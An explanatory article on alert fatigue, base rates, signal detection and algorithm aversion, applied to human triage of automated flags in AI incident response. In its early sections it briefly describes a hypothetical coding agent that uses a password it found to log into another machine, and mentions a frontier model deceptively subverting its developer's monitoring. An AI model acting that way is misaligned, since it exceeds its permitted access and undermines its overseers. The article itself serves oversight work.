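# Human discounting of automated alerts after detector errors, and what it means for AI incident response

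## Alerts, error rates and when ignoring an alert is reasonable

Automated detectors, such as hospital bedside monitors, air traffic conflict warnings and network intrusion detectors, watch for rare trouble. When a measurement crosses a threshold, the detector raises an alert (or flag), and a person decides whether to act on it. Detectors sometimes flag harmless events and miss real trouble, and people who have seen a detector err may give its next alert less weight. Researchers study this discounting under several names, including the cry-wolf effect (slower or rarer responses to alerts after false alarms) and algorithm aversion (avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative). The same problem now arises in AI incident response, where reviewers sort automated flags about the behaviour of AI systems and their users.

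Some discounting is sensible, because a reviewer who has closed a thousand false alerts has learned something about the detector. Whether they discount its alerts by the right amount can be worked out with some arithmetic.

### The path of one alert

AI incident response is the work of detecting, investigating, containing and reporting harmful or unauthorised behaviour by an AI system or its users. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, divides this work into five phases in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025): preparation; detection and analysis; containment; eradication and recovery; and a review after the incident. Alerts belong to the detection and analysis phase.

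Suppose a company rents out an AI agent that writes software. One night the agent gets stuck on a task, finds a password in a file it had no reason to open, and uses it to log in to another machine. A classifier, a model that scores transcripts for signs of trouble, scores this one above the company's threshold, and an alert enters a queue. In the morning a reviewer may or may not open the alert. If they do, they read some of the transcript and either close the case or escalate it to someone who can investigate. This first sorting is called triage. Security operations centres, the teams that watch company networks, divide the work in much the same way. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a first tier of analysts who triage and a second tier who investigate.

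*AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists steps an AI provider can take if the investigator confirms the problem, such as revoking access to the model, rolling back to an earlier version known to be safe and restricting what agents can do. Microsoft's guidance on AI incident response puts containment before investigation, because a system can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a person sees the first. None of this happens if the reviewer leaves the flag unopened, or opens it with so little expectation of finding anything that they skim past the password.

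Which flags matter depends on the definition of an incident, and definitions vary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main ones. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" mostly by harm that has already occurred, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and sets reporting deadlines of 2, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm. California's SB 53 also covers some events that precede harm. One is a frontier model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. No injured person will come forward to report such an event, so the flag on the transcript may be the only evidence of it.

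### Four outcomes, and several rates with one name

Each case a detector examines has one of four outcomes. An alert is a true alert if the problem is present and a false alarm if it is not. Silence is a miss if the problem is present and a correct silence if it is not. The table shows the four outcomes for an invented detector that examines 1,000,000 agent transcripts, 100 of them harmful, with a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

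| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcript | 98 true alerts | 2 misses | 100 |
| Harmless transcript | 9,999 false alarms | 989,901 correct silences | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,097 | 989,903 | 1,000,000 |

The table's rows give the hit rate, which is the share of harmful transcripts that the detector flags (98 of 100), and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags (9,999 of 999,900). A reviewer sees only the first column, because the queue contains only flagged transcripts. In that column, 9,999 of 10,097 alerts are false, a false-alert share of about 99%. The positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that an alert is true, is therefore about 1%.

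Security papers often call the false-alert share the "false alarm rate". *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) collected the formulas that published papers use for the term. Besides the two above, some papers use the share of real attacks that the detector misses, others the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and others their sum. Under these five formulas, the detector in the table has a "false alarm rate" of 1%, 99%, 2%, 1.5% or 3%. Readers therefore need to check which formula each paper uses before comparing their rates.

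Nobody reads the 989,903 silent cases in the second column, so the two misses are discovered only if someone reports the damage. Such reports are common. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Why most alerts about rare problems are false

The PPV follows from Bayes' rule. A transcript is both harmful and flagged with probability equal to the base rate (how common harmful transcripts are) times the hit rate: 0.0001 × 0.98 = 0.000098. It is both harmless and flagged with probability 0.9999 × 0.01 = 0.009999. The PPV is the first of these as a share of their sum:

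PPV = (base rate × hit rate) / [(base rate × hit rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

which gives 0.0097, or about 1%. Improving the hit rate barely moves this figure, since a detector that caught all 100 harmful transcripts would still have a PPV of just under 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate moves it a great deal. At 0.1% the PPV rises to about 9%, and at 0.01% to about 49%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) brought this argument to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result by the test's accuracy while neglecting how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000 records. Even a detector that never misses needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000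 to reach a PPV of 66%. With a hit rate of 70%, the same false-alarm rate gives a PPV of 58%. If the installation instead tolerates 100 false alarms a day, the PPV drops to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's value more than its ability to recognise attacks does. Ndichu and colleagues still name this constraint as a primary driver of alert fatigue, and cite one operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

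These figures depend on what one counts as a case. Erbacher counts network packets and, using a 2011 traffic volume and a false-positive percentage of 0.37%, calculates 442,699 false positives an hour, enough to occupy almost 37,000 analysts at 12 alerts each per hour. Rather than staff such a queue, any organisation would group packets into sessions, merge duplicates and discard most of the rest before a person looked. In AI monitoring, the unit might be a single message, a whole transcript or a month of one customer's activity, and each choice gives a different base rate and a different PPV, even if the classifier is the same.

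Axelsson also predicted that if the PPV was low, the security officer would quickly learn to ignore every alarm, even with enough time to check them all. Axelsson acknowledged having no experiment on this from computer security, and relied on studies of process control in power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false.

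### Ability and caution

A reviewer who has stopped escalating true alerts may have become worse at recognising trouble, or may want more evidence before acting. Signal detection theory distinguishes these explanations. It assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence, and that real problems produce more on average than harmless cases, though the two bell-shaped distributions of evidence overlap. The observer, human or machine, picks a cut-off and labels anything above it a problem.

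Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two distributions in standard deviations:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(98%) is 2.05 and z(1%) is −2.33. A d' of zero means that the observer cannot tell problems from harmless cases at all. The criterion, c, locates the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the distributions:

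c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means that the observer demands a lot of evidence before responding "problem", and a negative c means that a little is enough. The transcript detector has a d' of 4.38 and a c of 0.14. Its d' makes it a very capable detector. By comparison, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports experiments in which the "accurate" aid had a d' of 2.3. Nearly all of the transcript detector's alerts are still false, because harmful transcripts are so rare. A reviewer would therefore be wrong to infer from the false alerts in the queue that the detector is bad at its job.

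The same two numbers describe the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer escalates 90% of the true alerts in the queue and 20% of the false ones, which gives a d' of 2.12 and a c of −0.22. Some months later, the same reviewer escalates only 70% of the true alerts. If only the reviewer's caution has changed, the share of false alerts escalated will also have fallen, to about 5%. If only ability has changed, that share will have risen to about 47%. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make this point about research on sustained attention, where studies have long reported hit rates alone, leaving it unclear whether tired observers see less or just respond less. They also warn that when the false-alarm rate starts near zero, it has almost no room to fall, so a stricter criterion looks just like lost sensitivity.

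Rest or training may help a reviewer who no longer recognises trouble, but one who requires stronger evidence before acting after a run of false alarms needs a reason to act on weaker evidence.

People also respond to a detector in two ways. Compliance means acting when it raises an alert, while reliance means taking no action when it is silent and getting on with something else. Douer and Meyer describe the two as somewhat independent, with different causes. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measure both as shifts from the criterion, or cut-off, that a person sets without help. Compliance is how far the cut-off drops when a red cue appears, and reliance is how far it rises when the cue is green. An AI company's review queue will seldom support either measurement in full. Its reviewers have no unaided baseline,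 and because they see only flagged transcripts, their records don't show how they would treat an unflagged one.

### When a check is worth its cost

A 1% PPV sounds like a licence to ignore the queue. It isn't one, because a check can be cheap next to the loss it prevents. The rule is to check an alert when

PPV × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose a check costs $50 and an uncaught harmful transcript costs $100,000, all of which a check would avoid. Checking is then worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds 50/100,000, or 0.05%. The detector's PPV is nearly twenty times that threshold, so each alert carries an expected loss of about $970. Checking all 10,097 alerts would cost roughly $505,000 and prevent $9.8 million of damage. The same rule justifies leaving transcripts that raised no alert unchecked. Only two of those 989,903 transcripts are harmful, so a $50 check would prevent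 20 cents of expected loss.

This rule appeared early in medicine. Under Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, restated in *The threshold model revisited*, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds the point at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility. *Decision curve analysis revisited* writes this threshold as L/(L + P), where L is the loss from treating a healthy person and P is the profit from treating a sick one. In the transcript example, L is $50 and P is $99,950 (the loss avoided less the price of the check), so the threshold is again 0.05%.

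*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) works out when an administrator should respond to an alarm and when it is better to ignore one. It assumes that failing to respond to an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. A large US test of detectors in 1998 had simulated a day's traffic at an Air Force base, with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 sessions. At that base rate, the administrator should set the detector to catch 72% of intrusions and respond to its alarms. If intrusions were rarer than about 7 in 100 million sessions, the administrator should never respond to an alarm. If they were more common than about 7 in 1,000, the administrator should treat every session as an intrusion, whatever the detector indicates. Ulvila and Gaffney reject fixed targets for false alarms of the kind Axelsson proposed, because no such target can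 be right for every combination of costs and base rates. They have the better case on what administrators should do, but Axelsson's forecast of what staff would do could still be correct, even where staff would be making a mistake.

The inputs to the rule are uncertain, and changing them can reverse the answer. With the same detector and the same $50 check, ignoring the alerts becomes reasonable if the loss avoided falls below about $5,150, or if the loss stays at its original value but harmful transcripts are rarer than about five in a million. "Loss avoided" also assumes that the reviewer recognises the problem and that someone can still do something about it. If a check succeeds half the time, the threshold doubles.

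A team may also ignore alerts because it has too few reviewers. According to Microsoft's guidance, an unnecessary escalation does little harm and a delayed one can do a lot. That is right for a single flag, but checking ten thousand flags at 12 an hour, the rate in Erbacher's calculation, would take about 840 hours. A team with 200 hours available should check the highest-scoring alerts and leave the rest, even though those would also be worth checking. Its reviewers would ignore three quarters of the queue without distrusting the detector, so a count of unopened alerts is poor evidence of discounting.

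### Justified and excessive discounting

Discounting here means giving an alert less weight because of the detector's earlier errors. It is justified if the new weight matches the detector's record, and excessive if the weight is lower than the record supports.

With a PPV of 1%, twenty alerts in a row will all be false about 82% of the time, and 200 in a row about one time in seven. Neither run is much of a reason to think worse of the detector. In the $50 example, even a run of 6,000 false alerts would turn up about one time in twenty if the PPV were exactly at the 0.05% threshold. Fifty false alerts are therefore far too few to justify giving up on the queue, at least if the alerts are independent and of one kind. Often they aren't. If one rule fires on every nightly backup and has never been right, its own record can justify dismissing its alerts on sight, but not dismissing the rest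 of the queue.

The type of error matters too. Suppose the reviewer learns that the detector's hit rate is 90% rather than 98%. The number of harmful transcripts it misses rises from two to ten, so reliance should weaken. But the PPV falls only from 0.97% to 0.89%, so compliance should hardly change. If instead the reviewer learns that the false-alarm rate is 2%, silence is as trustworthy as before. The PPV halves, but it is still almost ten times the threshold for checking.

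*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives a way to measure this distinction. An alert should lower a person's criterion and silence should raise it. The best gap between the two settings depends only on the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate, because the base rate and the payoffs cancel out. For the transcript detector, an alert multiplies the odds of harm by 98 (98% divided by 1%) and silence divides them by about 50. That is the weight the alert deserves, however rare harmful transcripts are. Meyer and Kuchar divide the gap a person actually uses by the best gap. A ratio of 1 means warranted trust, a lower ratio means too little trust and a higher one means too much. In their calculations, giving an aid too little weight does almost no damage when the aid is weak, since the person falls back on their own better judgement,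 but it does a lot of damage when the aid is much better than the person.

Their calculation assumes that the person's evidence and the detector's are independent once the true state of the case is fixed. This fits AI review badly, because a reviewer often reads the same transcript that the classifier scored. When the two sources overlap, the alert adds less to what the reviewer can see alone, so it should carry less weight after a full reading. The calculation is safer to use for deciding whether to open an alert than for deciding whether to escalate it.

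In Douer and Meyer's experiment, some students adjusted to an accurate aid only about half as much as they should have. Sixty students judged whether rectangles came from a "long" (defective) or a "short" (intact) population, helped by an aid that showed a red or green light. Students with a sensitivity (d') of 1 and the accurate aid should have moved their cut-off for calling a rectangle long by 3.9 standard deviations between green and red. They moved it by 2.0. Their combined d' was 2.0, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Students with a d' of 2.3 and a weak aid moved their cut-off by 0.7, the optimal amount.

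However, a ratio below 1 may have causes other than the detector's errors. Meyer and Kuchar review decades of experiments in which people adjusted their criteria too little in response to almost anything, including base rates and payoffs, which psychologists call "sluggish beta". The same people gave too much weight to cues that carried no information. To show that earlier errors caused a shortfall, an experiment has to compare people who saw the detector err with people who did not.

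## How people lose trust in a detector after seeing it err

An error lowers a reviewer's opinion of a detector only if the reviewer finds out about the error, blames the detector for it and expects the detector to err again. Reviewers won't find out if they never hear how the case ended, and if they attribute a false alarm to a freak event, they have little reason to think differently about the next alert. When a reviewer does blame the detector, how far their opinion should fall depends mostly on how much they already knew about it.

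### What one more false alarm should change

Suppose a reviewer has investigated 20 alerts from a detector and found 18 true and 2 false. A sensible estimate of the PPV is 18/20, or 90%. The next alert turns out to be false. The record now holds 18 true alerts out of 21, so the estimate should fall to 86%. Statisticians would represent the reviewer's opinion as a beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of the PPV whose two parameters act as running counts:

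estimated PPV = true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts)

A false alarm should lower someone's trust in a detector less if they have seen more of its alerts. After 180 true alerts and 20 false ones, a person would estimate that 90% of alerts are true, and one more false alarm should lower that estimate only to 89.6%. If a newcomer's 90% estimate is a hunch, worth about two alerts of experience, the same false alarm should lower it to 60%. A steep drop in trust therefore doesn't prove overreaction unless we know what the earlier estimate was based on.

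A reviewer who knows the 20-alert record and lowers their estimate of the detector's PPV to 70% after one false alarm has overreacted, because that gives the 20 alerts the weight of only three and a half. It would also be an overreaction to stop opening the alerts, because at the costs in the earlier transcript example, even a PPV of 70% is more than a thousand times the threshold for checking. A reviewer also overreacts if they lose more trust in a detector than in a colleague after the same mistake, when the two have equal records.

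The formula also applies only if the detector hasn't changed. If the vendor updated the software yesterday, the old record is weaker evidence of how the detector performs now, and a bigger fall in trust is reasonable.

### Five forecasting experiments

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) compared people who had seen an algorithm err with people who had not. In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about each real applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast the applicant's eventual percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model also forecast each applicant's rank from the same facts.

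The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true answers, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Before a final round of ten forecasts, every participant chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for the whole round. Each forecast that counted paid $1 if it came within 5 percentiles of the true answer.

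The other studies varied this design. Study 2 showed all 206 participants both forecasters and varied the payment rule. Studies 3a and 3b were run online. Their 410 and 1,036 participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers and were paid for only one forecast. In Study 4, 354 participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1.

The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* for Study 1 and *Reproducing the original findings* for Study 3b, give the number of people who chose the model in each condition.

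| Seen before choosing | Study 1: students | Study 3b: airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Own forecasts only | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| Model's forecasts only | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

In Study 1, 64% of participants who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 24% of those who had. In Study 3b, the shares were 57% and 43%. Seeing their own errors did not detectably change what participants chose.

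Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both forecasters watched the model do better than the human. Even these participants chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was not statistically significant in Study 3a (p = 0.11), but it was in Study 3b, a larger repeat of the same experiment. Dietvorst and his co-authors ran the repeat because some similar studies before Study 3a had given weaker results.

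### Correction or overreaction

Some of the lost confidence was a correction, because people started out expecting far too much of the model and seeing it err brought their estimates closer to its actual accuracy. In Study 1, the control group guessed that 47% of the model's forecasts would fall within 5 percentiles of the truth, while people who had seen only the model perform guessed 28%. The actual figure, calculated from the average bonus the model would have earned, was about 18%. In Study 3b, the model got 6 of the 50 states exactly right, while the control group expected 30 and people who had seen it perform expected about 15.

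Another measure from Study 3b, however, does suggest overreaction. The model's forecasts were off by about 4.4 ranks on average. The control group's guess of 5.1 was close, while people who had seen both forecasters guessed 6.5, though a few wild guesses may have raised that average. These same people put their own average error at 8.3 ranks. So 58% of them bet on themselves even though, by their own estimates, the model was more accurate.

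Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. This was the clearest mistake, though not a very expensive one. In Study 1, people's own forecasts would have earned an average of 40 cents less than the model's, out of a possible $10.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people forgive a human more readily than an algorithm. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4. Part of this pattern could be reasonable. People have years of experience of their own judgement, so another 15 results should barely change their opinion of it, whereas 15 results are all they know of the model. The human in Study 4 was a stranger, which may be why seeing that human's errors lowered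 confidence. This explanation would justify the uneven loss of confidence, but not choosing the forecaster that had just done worse.

### Why a machine's error might count for more

An old explanation, that people want perfect forecasts and think only a human can deliver them, can't fully account for the loss of trust. In Study 3b, participants in every condition thought the model was more likely than they were to forecast a state perfectly. Among people who held that view, seeing the model perform still cut the share betting on it from 63% to 55%. A weaker version of the explanation may still hold. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later work in which Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti found that people accept a higher chance of very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones. Human forecasters seem to offer that trade-off because they are more erratic.

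Another proposed cause is the belief that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. Participants in Dietvorst's experiments rated humans as better at learning from mistakes. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) reports seven preregistered studies based on this idea. In one, 200 people read that either a psychologist or an algorithm had judged personality traits correctly 80% of the time. They trusted the psychologist slightly more (4.99 against 4.62 on a seven-point scale) and thought the psychologist much more able to learn from mistakes (5.77 against 4.48).

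Other studies in the series led people to believe that an algorithm could improve. When the algorithm's record showed 60% correct in its first three months, 70% in its first six and 80% over its first year, trust in it rose from 4.48 to 5.00, level with trust in the psychologist. The same information did not raise trust in the psychologist, whom people apparently already expected to improve. In a study of 300 people choosing between the two, 27% picked the algorithm when they knew nothing about it, 51% when it had a flat 80% record and 66% when it had improved to 80%. The name alone could also make people more willing to use an algorithm, as 67% let a "machine learning algorithm" judge the quality of an artwork for them, compared with 44% for an "algorithm".

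Some of this reasoning is sound. If the figures are cumulative, as they appear to be, an algorithm that was right 70% of the time over six months and 80% over the year must have been right about 90% of the time in the second half, so it deserves more trust than one that was at 80% throughout. The belief that machines don't learn is also correct for many detectors, since a fixed rule will repeat the same false alarm until someone rewrites it. But in the experiments described here, Reich and colleagues tested reactions to a written record, and nobody watched the algorithm fail. In the choice study, disclosing a 20% error rate nearly doubled the share of people who chose the algorithm, so learning that a system errs can raise trust if people would otherwise know nothing about it.

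Errors on cases that people find easy may be especially damaging to trust. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites Papenmeier and colleagues, who found that people thought a predictive model was less accurate when it failed on tasks described as "easy" than on tasks described as "difficult" or "impossible", and Raux and Dreyfuss, who found a similar effect. The proposed explanation is that easy errors are more surprising and leave users less sure how the tool will perform.

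Losing more trust after an error on an easy case can also be rational. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that a detector is broken. A broken detector gets half of its cases wrong, while a working one gets 1% of easy cases and 30% of hard cases wrong. After one error on a hard case, the chance that the detector is broken rises to 8%, but after one error on an easy case it rises to 72%. However, cases that are easy for a person may not be easy for a machine. A classifier can fail on an odd spelling that any reader would understand, and still do very well on transcripts that would take the reader an hour.

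### Evidence against a general aversion

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from other people. This is compatible with Dietvorst's result, which concerns people who have seen an algorithm err. Most of the control group in Dietvorst's Study 1 also preferred the model. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no aversion in a preregistered experiment in which people evaluated answers to economic questions and received varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them.

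*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* is a more direct challenge. In its experiments, participants learned the size of an AI's or a human forecaster's previous error, then chose between the two. Aversion disappeared as the AI's error got smaller or the human's got larger. When both had made errors of the same size, people did not abandon the AI. They avoided it when its error was larger than they would expect from a person, but not when it merely did worse than they expected of an AI. The paper describes this as people "quite rationally updating" their view of which forecaster is better.

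That is hard to reconcile with participants who watched a model beat them and then bet on their own forecasts. The format of the evidence may explain the difference. A stated average is easy to compare, but someone who has watched 15 forecasts miss by various amounts has to work out the comparison themselves. The size of the model's advantage may also matter. The drop in Study 3b, where people made nearly twice the model's error, was much smaller than in Study 1, where people's error was closer to the model's. Those studies also differed in task, participants and payment, so this is only weak evidence.

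How harshly people judge an algorithm's error also depends on whether they think algorithms normally do the job. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, gave 1,199 people fictional cases in which a human or an algorithm made a mistake. In one case, an admissions officer or an admissions program failed to pick out 16 of 30 students who would never graduate. Participants who had read that humans usually did this job judged the program's error more harshly than the officer's. If they had read that programs usually did it, the gap shrank or vanished, and some turned against the human who had erred when recommending whom to use in future. Network security teams have used automated alerts for decades, so their analysts may be less prejudiced against algorithms that err than members of the public reading about college admissions.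 However, nobody in these experiments had worked with either decision-maker.

### Errors by language models and agents

Recent studies of chatbots find that reactions vary with the type of error and with who corrects it. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, 17.5% of users expressed a loss of trust after a hallucination (an answer the chatbot had made up), compared with 9.2% after a factual error. For another 20.1%, trust after a hallucination depended on how the system performed in future. About 12% blamed the factual error on the user's input rather than the chatbot. Only 14.4% believed that the AI could improve over time after a hallucination, and 10.3% believed this after a factual error.

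*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) found that a chatbot could repair trust by correcting its own mistake, although some participants' trust never returned to its earlier level. A correction from another source did not have the same effect. This is discouraging for detectors, because a human investigator, rather than the detector, usually identifies a false alarm.

One study did involve a detector that raised alerts. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 people used a language-model agent that wrote messages for them in a simulated group chat. A separate model checked each message for sensitive information. The researchers later labelled all 2,250 messages by hand and found 377 that disclosed something the user had wanted to keep private. The detector had caught 316 of these (84%) and had raised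 only three false alarms.

The detector missed 61 disclosures, all involving people whose agent had full access to their personal information. Within this group, the 56 people with at least one missed disclosure rated their trust 0.58 points lower on a seven-point scale than the 92 for whom the detector had caught every disclosure. There were only three false alarms, too few to analyse.

This is weak evidence that a miss reduces trust in a detector. Whether people experienced a miss depended on what the agent wrote rather than on random assignment, and the messages the detector missed may have differed from the others in other ways. Participants also rated their trust in the agent, not in the detector. Only about 63% of people in the full-access group recognised that the agent had disclosed something sensitive, and those with a miss were no more likely to recognise it than the rest, so some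 of them can't have been reacting to an error they had noticed. Zhang and colleagues also compared the groups on six measures and found a significant difference only for trust (p = 0.012), which would not pass a standard correction for six comparisons (p below about 0.008).

### From choosing a forecaster to answering an alert

The all-or-nothing choice in the 2015 experiments probably made aversion look stronger than it would in daily work. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested less restrictive choices in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a working paper they published in revised form in 2018. They told 288 people that a model's forecasts of students' test scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or do without them, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they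 could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% chose it. People who could adjust by up to 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by less than 5 on average. In a later experiment in the working paper, being able to adjust the forecasts also kept people from losing confidence in the model after it erred.

Alert reviewers already have more freedom than this, because they can overrule the detector on each case. Choosing whether to use a model for everything or not at all is more like deciding whether to mute a rule or switch off a detector than like triage.

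Most research on algorithm aversion measures either that kind of choice or a rating of trust, and neither shows what a person does when an alert arrives. A reviewer may distrust a detector but still open every alert because the job requires it, or may rate the detector highly but only skim its alerts. A forecast that is off by 20 percentiles is also neither a false alarm nor a miss, so these experiments can't separate a loss of compliance from a loss of reliance. Separating the two requires experiments in which people respond to alarms.

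## How false alarms and misses change responses to later alerts

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf* set out a theory of the cry-wolf effect. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* (Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz, 2023) summarizes the theory as saying that a warning system loses credibility when the threat doesn't appear, so people pay less attention to the next warning and do less to protect themselves. Later experiments measured how often and how fast people respond when some alerts are false, and tested whether misses have the same effect.

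### Answering a quarter of the alerts

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alerts, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. For about 90% of the students, the share of alerts they answered roughly matched the share they expected to be true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% took an all-or-none approach. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), a dissertation on the same students, Bliss reports that the urgency of the alert and the difficulty of the main task also modestly changed response rates.

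Probability matching also occurs outside alarm tasks. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe a general tendency to spread repeated choices across the options, even when this lowers the total reward.

Answering alerts only as often as they prove true is usually a bad policy, though it may feel like a fair compromise. Suppose that 25 of 100 alerts are true and that nobody can tell which. Someone who answers 25 at random will catch about 6 of the true alerts, miss the other 19 and answer about 19 false ones. They will be right about 62 or 63 of the 100 alerts, whereas ignoring every alert would make them right about 75. Answering every alert would make them right about only 25, but they would miss no true ones.

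Which of these is best depends on the costs. If a person answers a share r of the alerts, the average cost per alert is

r × cost of responding + (1 − r) × PPV × loss from an ignored true alert

This is a straight line in r, so the total loss is lowest at one end, which means answering either every alert or none. If an ignored true alert counts as ten units of loss and a response as one, then answering all 100 alerts gives a loss of 100 units, ignoring them all gives 250 and matching gives about 213. If an ignored true alert counts as only two units, the losses are 100, 50 and about 63. Matching always gives a higher loss than the better of the other two policies, unless an ignored true alert counts as exactly four units, when every policy gives the same loss.

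The argument fails if people can tell true alerts from false ones even slightly, because answering a well-chosen quarter of the alerts is worth more than answering a random quarter. It can also be worth answering a few alerts to find out whether the detector has improved. Neither point is a reason to make the response rate rise and fall with the PPV.

### Four experiments in a simulated chemical plant

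In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) varied the share of alerts that were false (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%) in a study of 256 people. Participants did arithmetic to order supplies for a simulated chemical plant while an automatic quality check inspected a container of the finished product about every ten seconds. A red light was the alert, and a green light indicated that the container was fine. They had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass.

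The detector had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40% in every group. The researchers varied its positive predictive value (PPV) by changing the base rate of faulty containers from about 5% to about 82%. Participants practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw the detector's exact record. They therefore had little reason to misjudge how often it was wrong.

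| Experiment | People | Could they check an alert? | Other tasks | Main response when 90% of alerts were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No | One | Ignored most, acting on about 16% |
| 2 | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | One | Checked almost all |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | One | Checked most |
| 4 | 60 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | Two | Ignored most |

In Experiment 1, where people could not check the alerts, they acted on almost every alert when 10% or 30% were false, but on about 16% when 90% were false. Few individuals were probability matching, although the averages looked like it. Of the 35 people for whom at least half of the alerts were false, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alerts, 16 acted on some and 3 acted on nearly all. All-or-none responding was much more common than in Bliss's experiment, perhaps because Manzey and colleagues gave people the exact figures.

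Ignoring the alerts was often the right decision in Experiment 1. Participants gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, so the best policy was to ignore every alert if most were false. If anything, people gave poor alerts too much weight. Those who responded to some of the alerts responded to an average of 20% when 10% were true, and to 47% when 30% were true. The experiment therefore shows a strong cry-wolf effect but no excessive discounting. In a real plant, where a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm, the same behaviour could be disastrous. Manzey and colleagues recommend making responses mandatory in such cases, as they are for pilots who receive collision-avoidance alerts.

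In Experiment 2, participants could open a heat image of the container that always showed whether it was faulty, though they couldn't work on the supply orders while viewing it. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. In the groups where 70% or 90% of alerts were false, only two people ignored more than half of them, and nobody ignored more than 90%. Oddly, people made better decisions when more of the alerts were false. They were right about 98% of alerts when 90% were false, because they checked, and about 87% when only 10% were false, because they often acted without checking.

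People got less done in the other task because of this care. In the three groups with the worst alerts, they completed about 61 supply orders, compared with 75 in Experiment 1. At 1.5 points an order, that is a loss of about 21 points. With 90% of alerts false, checking every alert instead of ignoring them all would prevent about four wrong decisions per 100 containers, which is worth about 17 points. On these rough figures, the checking gained nearly as many points as it lost, although Manzey and colleagues call it "over-checking".

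Making each check take almost twice as long in Experiment 3 hardly changed this, and only three of the 60 participants ignored more than 80% of the alerts. But when Experiment 4 added a third task, replacing the plant's coolant, people ignored most of the alerts if 90% were false, and three of the twelve people in that group ignored more than nine in ten. When 70% were false, checking was still the most common response. An earlier experiment by Bliss and Dunn also found that a heavier workload strengthened the cry-wolf effect.

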